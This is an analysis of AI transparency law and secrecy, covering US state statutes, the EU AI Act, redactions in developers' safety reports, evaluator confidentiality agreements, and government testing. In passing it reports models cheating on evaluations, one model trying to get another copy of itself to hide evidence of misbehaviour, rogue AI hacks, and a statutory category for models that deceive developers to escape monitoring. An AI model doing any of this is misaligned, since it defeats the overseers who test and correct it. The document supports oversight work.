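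The statutes give developers considerable freedom to be vague. SB 53 requires "summaries" of risk assessments and their results, without a minimum level of detail, and a framework need only describe how the developer "approaches" each topic. Developers can also be fined for breaking their own frameworks, which makes precise promises legally riskier than vague ones. New York's version requires a framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the same topics. This wording gives the state's regulator a better basis for rejecting a vague framework, but the law still requires only summaries in transparency reports.

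Suppose that Larkfield drops its black box and considers three replacements:

- "We assessed biological risks in accordance with our framework."
- "We assessed biological risks and added safeguards before release."
- "In a trial with novices, the model exceeded our threshold for serious help with biological weapons, so we added safeguards before release."

The first sentence probably breaks the law, because it mentions an assessment but gives no result. The third is a fair summary and reveals nothing about the grading program. The second is harder to judge. It contains nothing false, and Larkfield could argue that the added safeguards imply the result. But companies also add safeguards as a precaution, so a reader would not learn that the model had crossed the threshold.

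The ban on misleading statements could still apply if Larkfield's incomplete report gave the impression that the model had stayed below the threshold. But proving this would be harder under the current New York act than under the June 2025 version, which explicitly barred misleading omissions and required developers to keep detailed test records. SB 53 requires a developer to retain "the unredacted information", which may not cover information that was never in the document. An investigator two years later might find that Larkfield had lawfully discarded its trial data.

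Harsher penalties for redaction could make this problem worse unless the rules also specify what a summary must contain. Outsiders who see a redaction at least know that something exists and have a claim to test. *Trust but Verify* lists the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make. That choice may matter more for redactions than any change to the list of permitted grounds.

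### What only state officials receive

Some safety information goes to the state and never appears in a public document. In California, a large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summary is due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. The office must limit access to staff who need to know. Martinez points out that the right to redact covers only published documents, so a developer cannot black out trade secrets in these summaries, although it can still decide what to put in them.

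Developers must also report critical safety incidents. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe one has occurred. A report needs to include little more than the date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. Officials can share reports with other parts of government, but in California and Illinois they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, among other things. New York's office may consider those risks but doesn't have to.

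All three states exempt these incident reports from their public-records laws. California's legislature justified its exemption by finding that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, and didn't mention trade secrets in this finding. The exemption is broader than that reason requires, because it covers the whole report and has no end date, so it still applies after the developer has fixed the problem.

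New York's exemption may have a gap. It covers reports on internal use made under section 1421 of the act, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. Drafters probably made this mistake when they copied California's wording and moved the duty to a different section. Someone who requested the reports could argue that they are not exempt. But a court might well treat the reference to section 1421 as a slip, because the act also provides for confidential submission. Other exemptions in the public-records law could still apply.

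Many events that outsiders would call incidents are never reported through this channel. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover a hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener considers this a mistake. Under the statute's definition, theft of weights or loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and other harm counts only if it results from a catastrophic risk. The remaining category, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, requires evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk. A model that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone could fall outside all of these. The June 2025 version of RAISE was broader. It covered a model that acted without a user's request if this showed an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt.

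The public will see incident reports only through annual summaries. California must produce these from January 1, 2027, New York from 2028 and Illinois from 2029. Officials must anonymise and aggregate the incident data and leave out anything that would compromise a developer's trade secrets. Probably only a handful of companies meet the revenue and computing thresholds, and New York and Illinois will publish lists of the large developers that have registered. Describing an incident in any detail could easily reveal which company was involved, so the summaries may contain little more than counts.

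### How federal law could displace these rules

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. The Great American AI Act, a federal draft of June 2026, could do so only if Congress enacted it. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A confidentiality clause in such a contract could therefore override a duty to publish, at least if the developer could not comply with both.

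State officials can also accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of their own. California's Office of Emergency Services could approve a federal standard that doesn't require reports to the state, and it would then stop receiving reports from the developers that chose that standard. New York avoided this by requiring developers that choose a federal standard to send its office copies of their federal reports.

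California may tighten its own rules. On November 18, 2026, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) announced next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight.

### How to judge a redacted report

Larkfield's report shows how a reader who cannot see the full text can still work out whether a redaction is plausible and how much it matters.

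1. Check whether a statute required the document. The redaction rules apply to frameworks and transparency reports that a developer publishes in order to comply, including system cards used for that purpose. If Larkfield had published its trial as a voluntary research paper, it would not have had to explain what it removed.

2. List what the statute requires and look for each item. A transparency report from a large developer must summarise the risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps taken under the framework. Mark every item as present, redacted or missing. Larkfield has redacted its results and the involvement of its outside evaluator together, and the evaluator's involvement is unlikely to be a secret of any kind.

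3. Read the justification for each redaction. It should identify the kind of information as well as the ground. If one label covers several different things, as Larkfield's does, treat each of them as a separate claim.

4. Test the ground. For a trade secret, look for the same facts in earlier publications and ask what a competitor could do with them. For a security claim, ask how an attacker would use the passage.

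5. Consider whether a smaller redaction would have worked. Exact scores can often become a range, and a description of a method can leave out the step that makes it valuable.

6. Work out which of the developer's conclusions depend on the hidden text. If Larkfield wrote elsewhere that its safeguards had reduced the biological risk to an acceptable level, and all the evidence was behind the redaction, a reader should treat that conclusion as the company's opinion. The redaction is not evidence that the result was bad, since developers also redact good results when these reveal a useful technique.

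7. Find out whether anyone independent has read the full text. A statement that an evaluator "reviewed the report" is much weaker than a signed finding that the redactions were necessary and hid nothing that would change the conclusions. Check who paid the reviewer and whether it could publish a disagreement. In Illinois, look in the audit report for the description of what the auditor read.

8. Ask the developer for a narrower redaction. Every transparency report must include a way for a member of the public to contact the company. The statutes don't oblige it to reply, but a specific request is hard to dismiss: "Did the model cross your threshold, yes or no?" If the company refuses, send the request and its answer to the attorney general, with the passage and the weak ground identified. Do this well before the five years are up, because after that the developer may lawfully destroy the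 only full copy.

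## Obtaining information under the European Union's confidentiality rules

The EU gives its regulators a clearer right to read developers' secrets than California, New York or Illinois gives theirs. Under the AI Act of 2024, a developer of a general-purpose model must give its technical documentation to officials who ask for it. The officials must keep it confidential, and the public gets far less information. Article 2 applies the act to any company that places a model on the European market, wherever the company is based, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text.

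### Who receives what

Article 53 sets different duties for different audiences.

| Recipient | What the developer must provide | What a trade secret claim changes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office and national authorities | Technical documentation, on request | Officials must protect the secret, but the developer still has to hand it over |
| Companies that build on the model | Information about its capabilities and limits | The developer may hold back protected details |
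| The public | A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content | The developer may describe private data in general terms |

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, can request documentation on a model's architecture, size, training methods and computing power, most of which OpenAI left out of its GPT-4 report. For the most capable models, which the act classes as posing systemic risk, the documentation also covers safety tests and their results. If Larkfield sold its model in Europe, the AI Office could therefore ask for the biological-weapon trial that the company redacted from its public report.

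Companies that build on a model usually receive information about it through a contract, but the duty to provide that information comes from the statute, as Margoni and King (2026) point out in *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act*. A developer's standard terms should not be able to remove that duty.

Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and others who obtain information while applying the act to protect "confidential business information or trade secrets, including source code". It doesn't give developers a right to refuse a request for information. Margoni and King worry that developers will use the looser phrase, "confidential business information", for material that doesn't meet the legal definition of a trade secret. They argue that the two terms should mean the same thing.

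### How "strictly necessary" limits a request

Article 78 also requires authorities to "request only data that is strictly necessary" for assessing risks and exercising their powers. The act doesn't define "strictly necessary", but the natural reading is that officials must connect each item they request to a question they have to answer. Whether they can request material then depends on whether they need it, however secret or harmless it is.

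In Larkfield's case, the AI Office would need the trial's design and scores to check whether the company had assessed the biological risk properly. It would need the grading program's code only if it had reason to doubt the program's marks, and comparing them with the specialists' marks might settle that doubt. It would struggle to justify a request for every file the research team produced. A careful request would name the duty under investigation, the document sought, and the reason a summary would not be enough.

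A developer can still use the phrase to cause delay, by disputing that an item is necessary or offering a summary instead. But this is risky, because the Commission can fine the developer for failing to comply with a request.

### What developers can leave out of public documents

The Commission published a template for the training summary in July 2025. Developers must name the main public datasets they used and list the top 10 percent of the internet domains they scraped, by amount of content taken. They can describe private collections more generally. The template doesn't require developers to disclose their rules for finding and selecting data, which Margoni and King consider the most likely trade secrets in this area.

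The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, had argued that developers' secrets "need to be safeguarded at all costs". Open Future's *Advancing Training Data Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2024), written with a co-author from Mozilla, replied that a summary would not let a rival reconstruct the data, and that datasets anyone can download are not secret. This reply is convincing for lists of public sources. It would be weaker for the exact proportions of a training mixture, which the judge in *Bartz* thought a competitor could learn from, but the template doesn't require developers to disclose those.

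The template therefore leaves out most genuine secrets, which makes it somewhat less useful. According to the act's preamble, the summary should help copyright holders and others with legitimate interests to enforce their rights, but Margoni and King doubt that it gives them enough information to do so. For example, the owner of a small website may not find the site listed even if the developer copied every page. Developers also have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models they released before August 2025, so a missing summary for an older model is not yet a violation.

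Safety information falls under a separate document, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote at the Commission's request. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety chapter agree to give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model with systemic risk, without trade-secret redactions. They have to publish only summaries of these documents, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can leave out sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards if published. Unlike California's SB 53, the Code doesn't require them to explain each removal, so Europeans may learn more from a report that a developer publishes to comply with SB 53.

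The AI Office can find a developer in breach of the act even if the developer has signed the Code. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, notes in its preamble that such codes create no presumption of conformity.

### What the AI Office can demand in December 2026

The AI Office has had the power to enforce model developers' duties since August 2, 2026. It can request documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the market. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers.

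Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand a model's weights, source code and "all levels of access granted to employees" when it evaluates the model. The regulation entered into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record the testers' actions. Outside experts who test for the Commission must promise confidentiality, and the Commission must consider any contracts they had with developers in at least the previous 12 months. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent infringement and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

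The regulation also lets the Commission test secrecy claims in proceedings that could lead to a fine. The Commission can set a deadline for a company to justify its claim for each document or part of a document, supply a redacted version and describe what each redaction covers. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. It can also disclose a genuine secret if there is an overriding interest in doing so. The company then has a week to object, and if it does, the Commission must issue a reasoned decision and wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

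This procedure is close to the passage-by-passage approach of the federal court in northern California, but the Commission doesn't have to demand a justification, so a weak claim may go unexamined. The procedure also doesn't cover routine requests made outside such proceedings. It does little for the public, because access to the Commission's file goes mainly to the accused developer's outside lawyers and technical experts, who can read other companies' secrets under strict terms.

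The Digital Omnibus left Articles 53 and 78 and the powers over models unchanged, but it strengthened the AI Office's position on AI systems, the products that companies build from models. The office now has sole responsibility for supervising most systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, such as a developer's own chatbot. In supervising them, it can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and impose daily penalties on a company that resists. Its inspection power doesn't extend to premises outside the EU, such as a laboratory in San Francisco.

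The office can also order a company to keep data needed to check a system's compliance. Such an order might have stopped Larkfield from discarding its trial records, as SB 53 may allow it to do. However, the trial tested a model, and Larkfield could argue that an order about its chatbot doesn't cover the trial's records.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the right to an independent decision

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had rated her a poor risk. The company cited trade secrecy when the data protection authority ordered it to explain its method to her. The Austrian court handling the case believed that the information the company had given her suggested she was creditworthy, although the actual assessment had led to the refusal.

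In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company in this position must give "the allegedly protected information" to the competent authority or court, which then balances the interests and decides how much the customer may see. The Court also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. It did not require the company to give the customer its algorithm, since a complex formula would explain little to her. Telling her how different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

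The ruling interprets Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, which lets people obtain an explanation of automated decisions about themselves. A researcher has no comparable right to Larkfield's trial results, and the ruling doesn't create one.

Margoni and King argue that the reasoning extends beyond personal data. They cite *Antea Polska*, a 2022 case about public contracts, in which the same court held that a public body cannot simply accept a bidder's claim to a trade secret, but must ask for evidence and assess the claim itself. Even if the claim is valid, the body must disclose the essential content in neutral form as far as possible.

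The two cases give good support to the rule that when EU law already entitles someone to information, the company holding it should not make the final decision on whether it stays secret. They give much less support to new rights of access. Under the AI Act, this reasoning applies best to the public training summary, because Article 53 already requires developers to publish it. A developer that left out a required item on secrecy grounds should expect to justify the omission to the AI Office. Margoni and King expect such disputes to reach the Court of Justice, which could still limit its ruling to personal data.

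### Can a developer block regulators by claiming secrecy?

In *Secrecy Without Oversight*, Gauci argues that under the European Union's rules, regulators have to show that the data they request is strictly necessary, whereas a company can claim a trade secret with little evidence. He predicts that developers will redact documents or refuse to provide them, and that authorities will have to litigate before they see important material.

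Article 78 doesn't support the strongest version of this argument, because it restricts what officials may do with secrets but doesn't excuse developers from providing them. Gauci was writing in July 2025, a year before the Commission adopted its procedural rules. He wanted companies to have 30 days to justify a secrecy claim, after which regulators would get the material automatically. The new rules let the Commission set its own deadlines for access to a model and for justifying a claim. Delay is still possible, depending largely on whether the AI Office has the staff and the will to press a large developer. Gauci's concern about unchecked claims applies better to the public summaries, since developers write them and outsiders can't compare them with the full records.

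Other critics want legislators to remove trade-secret protection from areas of significant public interest. Keller and Aplin (2026), in *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, object that this would probably lead to "uncertainty, over-inclusion and ineffectiveness". They would rather involve third parties in the process and have stewards act for the public interest. Margoni and King describe Keller and Aplin as favouring independent bodies that mediate between companies' secrecy claims and the public's claims to information, with disclosures tailored to particular purposes and audiences.

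An exception in Article 78 illustrates Keller and Aplin's concern. It lifts the duty of confidentiality in the cases covered by Article 5 of the Trade Secrets Directive, which include revealing wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. An official who wanted to publish Larkfield's result would have to guess whether concealing that a safety threshold had been crossed counts as wrongdoing, and the exception doesn't require anyone to publish. A broader exception could expose too much. If a law removed protection from all "information about biological risk", Larkfield might lose protection for its grading program as well as its result.

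These objections are weaker against a duty to publish a specific fact. For example, a law could require each developer to state whether a model crossed the developer's own danger threshold. Neither officials nor developers would have to guess what the law covered.

The AI Act already contains part of what Keller and Aplin propose. Independent experts can test models for the Commission, and a company that builds on a model can complain about its developer and comment before the Commission closes the resulting case. Researchers and journalists have no similar role. The EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers access to data from large online platforms, but legislators would probably have to amend the AI Act to give them similar access to AI developers' data. Margoni and King also suggest a public register of anonymised decisions on secrecy claims, so that developers and outsiders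 could see which arguments succeed.

For now, people outside these groups can use Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's general law on access to documents, which lets anyone who lives in the EU ask the Commission for a document it holds. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest, which the person asking will usually have to show. A request for Larkfield's whole file would almost certainly fail. But the Commission must release any part of a document that the exceptions don't cover, so a request for only the passage in which the AI Office recorded whether the model had crossed its threshold would have a better chance.

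## Judging confidentiality agreements with outside evaluators

Larkfield's outside evaluator had to sign an NDA before reading everything the company blacked out of its biological-weapon test. That contract determines whether the evaluator can tell anyone else what it thinks of the test. Real evaluators are in a similar position. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers and evaluators almost always negotiate these contracts one by one and keep them confidential. Readers of an evaluator's report therefore usually can't tell what the evaluator was free to write.

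### What evaluators get for signing

Most evaluators use a model as any customer would, by sending it prompts and reading the replies. They can't learn this way how the model behaves without its safeguards, how the developer trained it, or what it wrote in its chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it answers. They also can't test a model before release unless the developer grants early access. Developers usually want an NDA before they share any of this, partly to keep their trade-secret protection.

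METR, a nonprofit that tests whether developers could lose control of their AI agents, signs confidentiality agreements with developers. For its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final model, a "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought and answers to a questionnaire about risk. OpenAI also told METR about internal incidents, including some in which the model had tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR's public report mentions these attempts, which ordinary customers could not have discovered by testing the product.

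Deeper access can also make test results more reliable. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning caught many cases of cheating and helped show that the model was probably not underperforming on purpose. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods made this evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

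Confidentiality agreements keep readers from checking claims that rest on confidential material. In November 2025, METR forecast that for the next six months OpenAI's models would still fail more than half the time at software tasks that take an expert over 20 hours. METR listed the assurances from OpenAI that its assessment relied on, such as that training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and said it had not verified them. For the assumptions behind the 20-hour limit, METR wrote in the list only that OpenAI had shared confidential information.

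### The terms that decide what the public learns

The definition of confidential information is the first thing to check, because most other clauses depend on it. A narrow definition covers what the developer hands over, such as documents and passwords, while a broad one covers everything "relating to the evaluation", including the evaluator's own measurements. Under the broad definition, Larkfield's evaluator could not reveal that the model had crossed the danger threshold, even if the evaluator had run the trial itself.

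Many contracts also let the developer read a report before publication. This is reasonable if the developer may only mark secrets for removal. If publication requires the developer's approval of the whole report, the developer has a veto. A right of review with no deadline can have nearly the same effect, since the developer could delay a critical report until after the model's launch.

The evaluator also needs the right to describe the conditions it worked under. Brundage and colleagues found that testing windows rarely exceed a few weeks and often last only days. A finding of no serious problems is much weaker evidence after three days of testing than after three months, and weaker still if the developer refused to provide the version without safeguards.

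A time limit on confidentiality suits some secrets better than others. Details of an unreleased model can become public when the model is released, and old training totals soon lose their value, as the judge in *Bartz* found. A developer will reasonably resist an expiry date for its source code or training methods, because the evaluator could disclose them after that date.

Most NDAs permit disclosures that the law requires. This exception may not help an evaluator who discovers a danger to the public, since the law may allow a warning without requiring one. Martinez identifies the same gap in developers' contracts with their suppliers, because some disclosures under SB 53 are discretionary. She advises the parties to name the safety disclosures that the law requires or permits instead of relying on standard wording. An evaluator could ask for a similar clause that requires the evaluator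 to notify the developer first if there is time.

A non-disparagement clause forbids even criticism that reveals nothing confidential. It could stop an evaluator from calling a published safety framework weak. The clause protects no technical secret, so an evaluator has no good reason to accept it.

### METR and the right to block a report

METR has described its terms in unusual detail. Its reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both open with a note that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve them. In the GPT-5.6 Sol report, METR explains that it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the review would look for confidential material and leave conclusions about risk alone. METR did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and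 METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

OpenAI did approve some unflattering findings. The GPT-5.6 Sol report says METR caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. After the GPT-5 report of August 2025, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed: details of OpenAI's assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none of it affected the conclusions.

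In spring 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had an even broader power, to veto publication altogether. METR agreed that the risk was very low but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to establish it.

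Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five had initially given answers that suggested it could. Anthropic followed up with them, but METR learned from its correspondence with the company that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR called the published claim inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it. Anthropic redacted nothing from the review. METR (2026) published its original review alongside an updated one that took the expected corrections into account, so readers could see what had changed.

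These cases are good evidence that developers sometimes allow criticism to be published, but not of how often they block it, because a blocked report never appears and the NDA may stop the evaluator from mentioning it. Anthropic's agreement reduced this problem by letting METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. If the review had then not been published, people would have asked why. Evaluators who can't remove a developer's veto should at least try to secure the right to disclose that a review is under way.

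Confidentiality also affects what evaluators say outside their reports. In February, METR (2026) published extracts from its confidentiality policy, which tells staff not to use non-public information when commenting on developers. Staff may make specific points that public information supports, but should avoid general remarks, such as that no developer has a model close to a given ability. Even confirming that METR lacks access to a model is treated as a possible slip, because people could work out by elimination which models it can access. These precautions help METR keep developers' trust, but they also prevent some of the best-informed people in the field from giving a frank overall opinion in conversation.

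Less is known about other evaluators' terms. Brundage and colleagues say that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has run pilots in which developers gave it deeper access than usual. They add that contracts often limit what private evaluators can publish about specific audits. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside assessments without naming the assessors, and it is usually unclear whether they may discuss their work.

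### How Epoch AI came to conceal its sponsor

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research organisation Epoch AI announced in November 2024. Epoch kept the problems unpublished so that developers could not train models on them. As Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI announced on December 20 that its o3 model had solved about 25 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for earlier models. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions.

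Epoch acknowledged OpenAI's support in its paper only on the day of the o3 announcement, and did not explain OpenAI's access at the time. In January 2025, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a LessWrong post, complained that mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. The more than 60 contributors had also signed NDAs, but these covered only the problems, according to The Decoder.

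Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied to the post that the contract "specifically prevented us from disclosing information about the funding source" and OpenAI's access to the data, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* gives a slightly different account. Epoch needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, asked for it before the November announcement and received it shortly before the o3 announcement. But the contract had never stopped Epoch from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, so part of the silence was Epoch's own choice. Both accounts can be true if Epoch could mention a sponsor without naming it, which Besiroglu says it did with some mathematicians.

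OpenAI owned the 300 problems it had commissioned, though Epoch was preparing a set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not see. Besiroglu also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material. Readers needed these facts to judge the o3 score, even if OpenAI kept its promise, because a developer can use a test to guide its research without training on the answers.

Epoch could publish evaluations of any model on the problems, so OpenAI could not veto its conclusions. METR was in roughly the opposite position, since it could fully describe the conditions it worked under but OpenAI could block some of its conclusions. Restricting either kind of disclosure can mislead the public. Keeping the problems secret was justified because publishing them would have spoiled the test, but keeping the sponsor secret protected no technical information.

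### How much control developers need

Developers have a good case for some control over what evaluators publish. Martinez quotes a 2023 comment in which Anthropic warned that audits can expose trade secrets and private data, especially when third parties carry them out. An evaluator that works for several developers might also carry ideas between them. And without an NDA, developers might refuse to give evaluators early access. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' industry body, accepts that outside assessments can add independence and build confidence in safety claims, but supports them only "where appropriate".

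METR agrees with much of this. It thinks it is "very reasonable" for developers to check reports for sensitive intellectual property, and that early experiments with outside evaluation benefit from avoiding the friction of formal oversight. But it wants future agreements to limit the developer's review to redactions, so the remaining disagreement is over the general veto.

A developer could defend the veto by arguing that a conclusion can itself reveal a secret. For example, rivals could learn what the developer is working on from a report that an unreleased model can do something new. That is a fair reason to delay publishing the conclusion until the model is released, but after that rivals can try the model themselves. A developer may also fear that an evaluator will make mistakes. The evaluator can address this by showing the developer a draft, as METR did when it sent Anthropic a list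 of disagreements and later a full draft. The evaluator should then decide which corrections to accept.

Evaluators have little bargaining power while testing is voluntary. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model, which may tempt them to soften criticism. A legal requirement for outside evaluation could help, because a developer that needs an evaluator is less able to insist on a veto. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to obtain independent external evaluations, at least if they can find qualified assessors.

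Government evaluators have their own agreements with developers, but some of their advice also applies to private evaluators. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends maximum transparency by default. According to a summary by the UK's AI Security Institute, the Canadian approach still withholds details that could help someone build a weapon or break a model's safeguards. Under that approach, Larkfield's evaluator would publish the trial's purpose and general method but keep its tasks secret.

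### Researchers with no agreement

A researcher who signs no agreement with a developer can publish without its approval, but usually has to wait until the model is released. METR has also worked this way, and its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 2025 evaluations of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with no company involvement.

Such researchers still have to accept the terms of service to use a developer's product, and those terms may forbid the behaviour they want to test. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Larkfield notices customers who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts, as criminals have already done. The researcher can't ask for special access, because Larkfield might then treat the accounts differently. But posing as an abusive customer probably breaches the terms, and Larkfield could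 close the accounts or sue.

A safe harbour would protect this researcher. It is a developer's promise or a statutory rule that people will not be punished for good-faith safety research if they meet certain conditions. Brundage and colleagues want policymakers and developers to create targeted safe harbours for researchers who follow established best practices, without leaving a gap in liability for harm. In January 2026 they still listed this as a step to be taken, so a particular developer may not offer one.

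Even a policy labelled a safe harbour may be too narrow. A policy written for conventional security research might cover a bug that exposes customers' passwords but not a prompt that gets the model to explain how to make a poison. A promise not to sue is also of limited use if the developer can still close the researcher's account halfway through a study. If the policy requires the developer's consent before publication, the researcher has accepted the same veto as an evaluator under an NDA but doesn't get the extra access that evaluator has.

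### Standards for independence

Eight organisations, including METR, RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. Brundage and colleagues describe its first standard, AEF-1, as a recommended baseline for drafting agreements between evaluators and developers. Under AEF-1, payment must not depend on the results, and evaluators must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. The forum's founders are evaluators, so the standard binds only developers that agree to a contract including it. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements for testing before release, so outsiders can compare some of their terms with the standard.

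Brundage and colleagues propose stricter rules for full audits. Lead auditors should own no direct shares in the company they audit, and people who move between auditors and developers should observe a cooling-off period. An audit firm should not earn a large part of its revenue from one client. Other industries often set the limit at 10 or 15 percent of annual fees, but Brundage and colleagues think AI may need a higher limit because there are few frontier developers. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. The paper's many authors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, so the proposals partly reflect what evaluators want for themselves.

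An auditor paid a fixed fee may still hope that the client will hire it again. The paper therefore calls for payment models that avoid direct dependence on the audited company, with progress by the end of 2026. One proposal in Tech Policy Press would have frontier companies pay into a common fund for assessments. METR takes no payment for its evaluations and says on its website that it can't accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it does use large amounts of free computing credit from developers. Neither a common fund nor charitable donations would remove evaluators' deeper dependence on the developer, since only the developer can grant access to its next model.

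### Checklist for an evaluator's agreement

The test for each clause is whether the developer could use it to hide an unwelcome conclusion that contains no secret. The wording in the middle column protects technical secrets, or at least leaves the evaluator free to reach and publish its own conclusions. The wording in the right column gives the developer control over those conclusions. A lawyer should adapt the samples to the contract and the country.

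| Term | Wording to accept | Wording to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "Confidential Information means the technical material listed in Schedule A, unless it is or becomes public." | "Confidential Information means all information relating to the evaluation, including its findings." |
| Review | "The Developer has ten working days to mark Confidential Information for removal. It may suggest factual corrections, which the Evaluator may decline." | "The Evaluator shall publish nothing without the Developer's written approval." |
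| Redactions | "The Evaluator may mark each removal and state whether it affects the conclusions." | "The Evaluator shall not reveal that it removed anything." |
| Conditions | "The Evaluator may disclose who funded the work, the dates, the access it received or was refused, and the Developer's review rights." | "The existence and terms of this agreement are confidential." |
| Time limit | "Test results for an unreleased model remain confidential until its release or for six months, whichever is sooner." | "The Evaluator's duty to keep its findings confidential has no end date." |
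| Danger to the public | "The Evaluator may report a serious safety risk to a competent authority whenever the law requires or permits it." | "The Evaluator may disclose information only under a court order." |
| Criticism | No clause is needed, because the definition already protects secrets. | "The Evaluator shall not make statements that may harm the Developer's reputation." |
| Payment | "The fee is fixed and falls due on delivery of the report, whatever it concludes." | "The final instalment falls due when the Developer approves the report." |

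## Finding out what government testers learned

A private evaluator can publish only what its contract allows. Government agencies that test AI models also sign confidentiality terms, but freedom-of-information laws let anyone request their records. The United States and the United Kingdom each have an agency that tests models before release. Both depend on developers' consent, and the US agency has kept most of its findings from the public.

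### What the testing agreements provide

The American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became CAISI in 2025. By October 2026 the administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The British tester is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

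| Date | Parties | Form | What is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US institute with Anthropic and OpenAI | Memoranda of understanding | An announcement |
| February and July 2025 | UK government with Anthropic, then OpenAI | Memoranda of understanding | The text, which doesn't set terms for testing particular models |
| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | "Agreements" | An announcement |
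| By May 2026 | CAISI with Anthropic and OpenAI, renegotiated | Updated memoranda | That they exist |
| August 2026 | White House framework for companies that choose to join | Voluntary framework | The executive order behind it |

The American agreements are unpublished. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the 2024 memoranda, which gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024) describes the memoranda as not legally binding. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they didn't provide for public transparency about the tests.

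NIST's announcement of the 2026 agreements, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, says that developers often give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, that staff from other agencies can take part in testing, and that some testing can happen in classified settings. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that had not been released. A spokesperson told Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) that the older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI "reflect updated MOUs", but nobody published the updates. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that later in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the new agreements.

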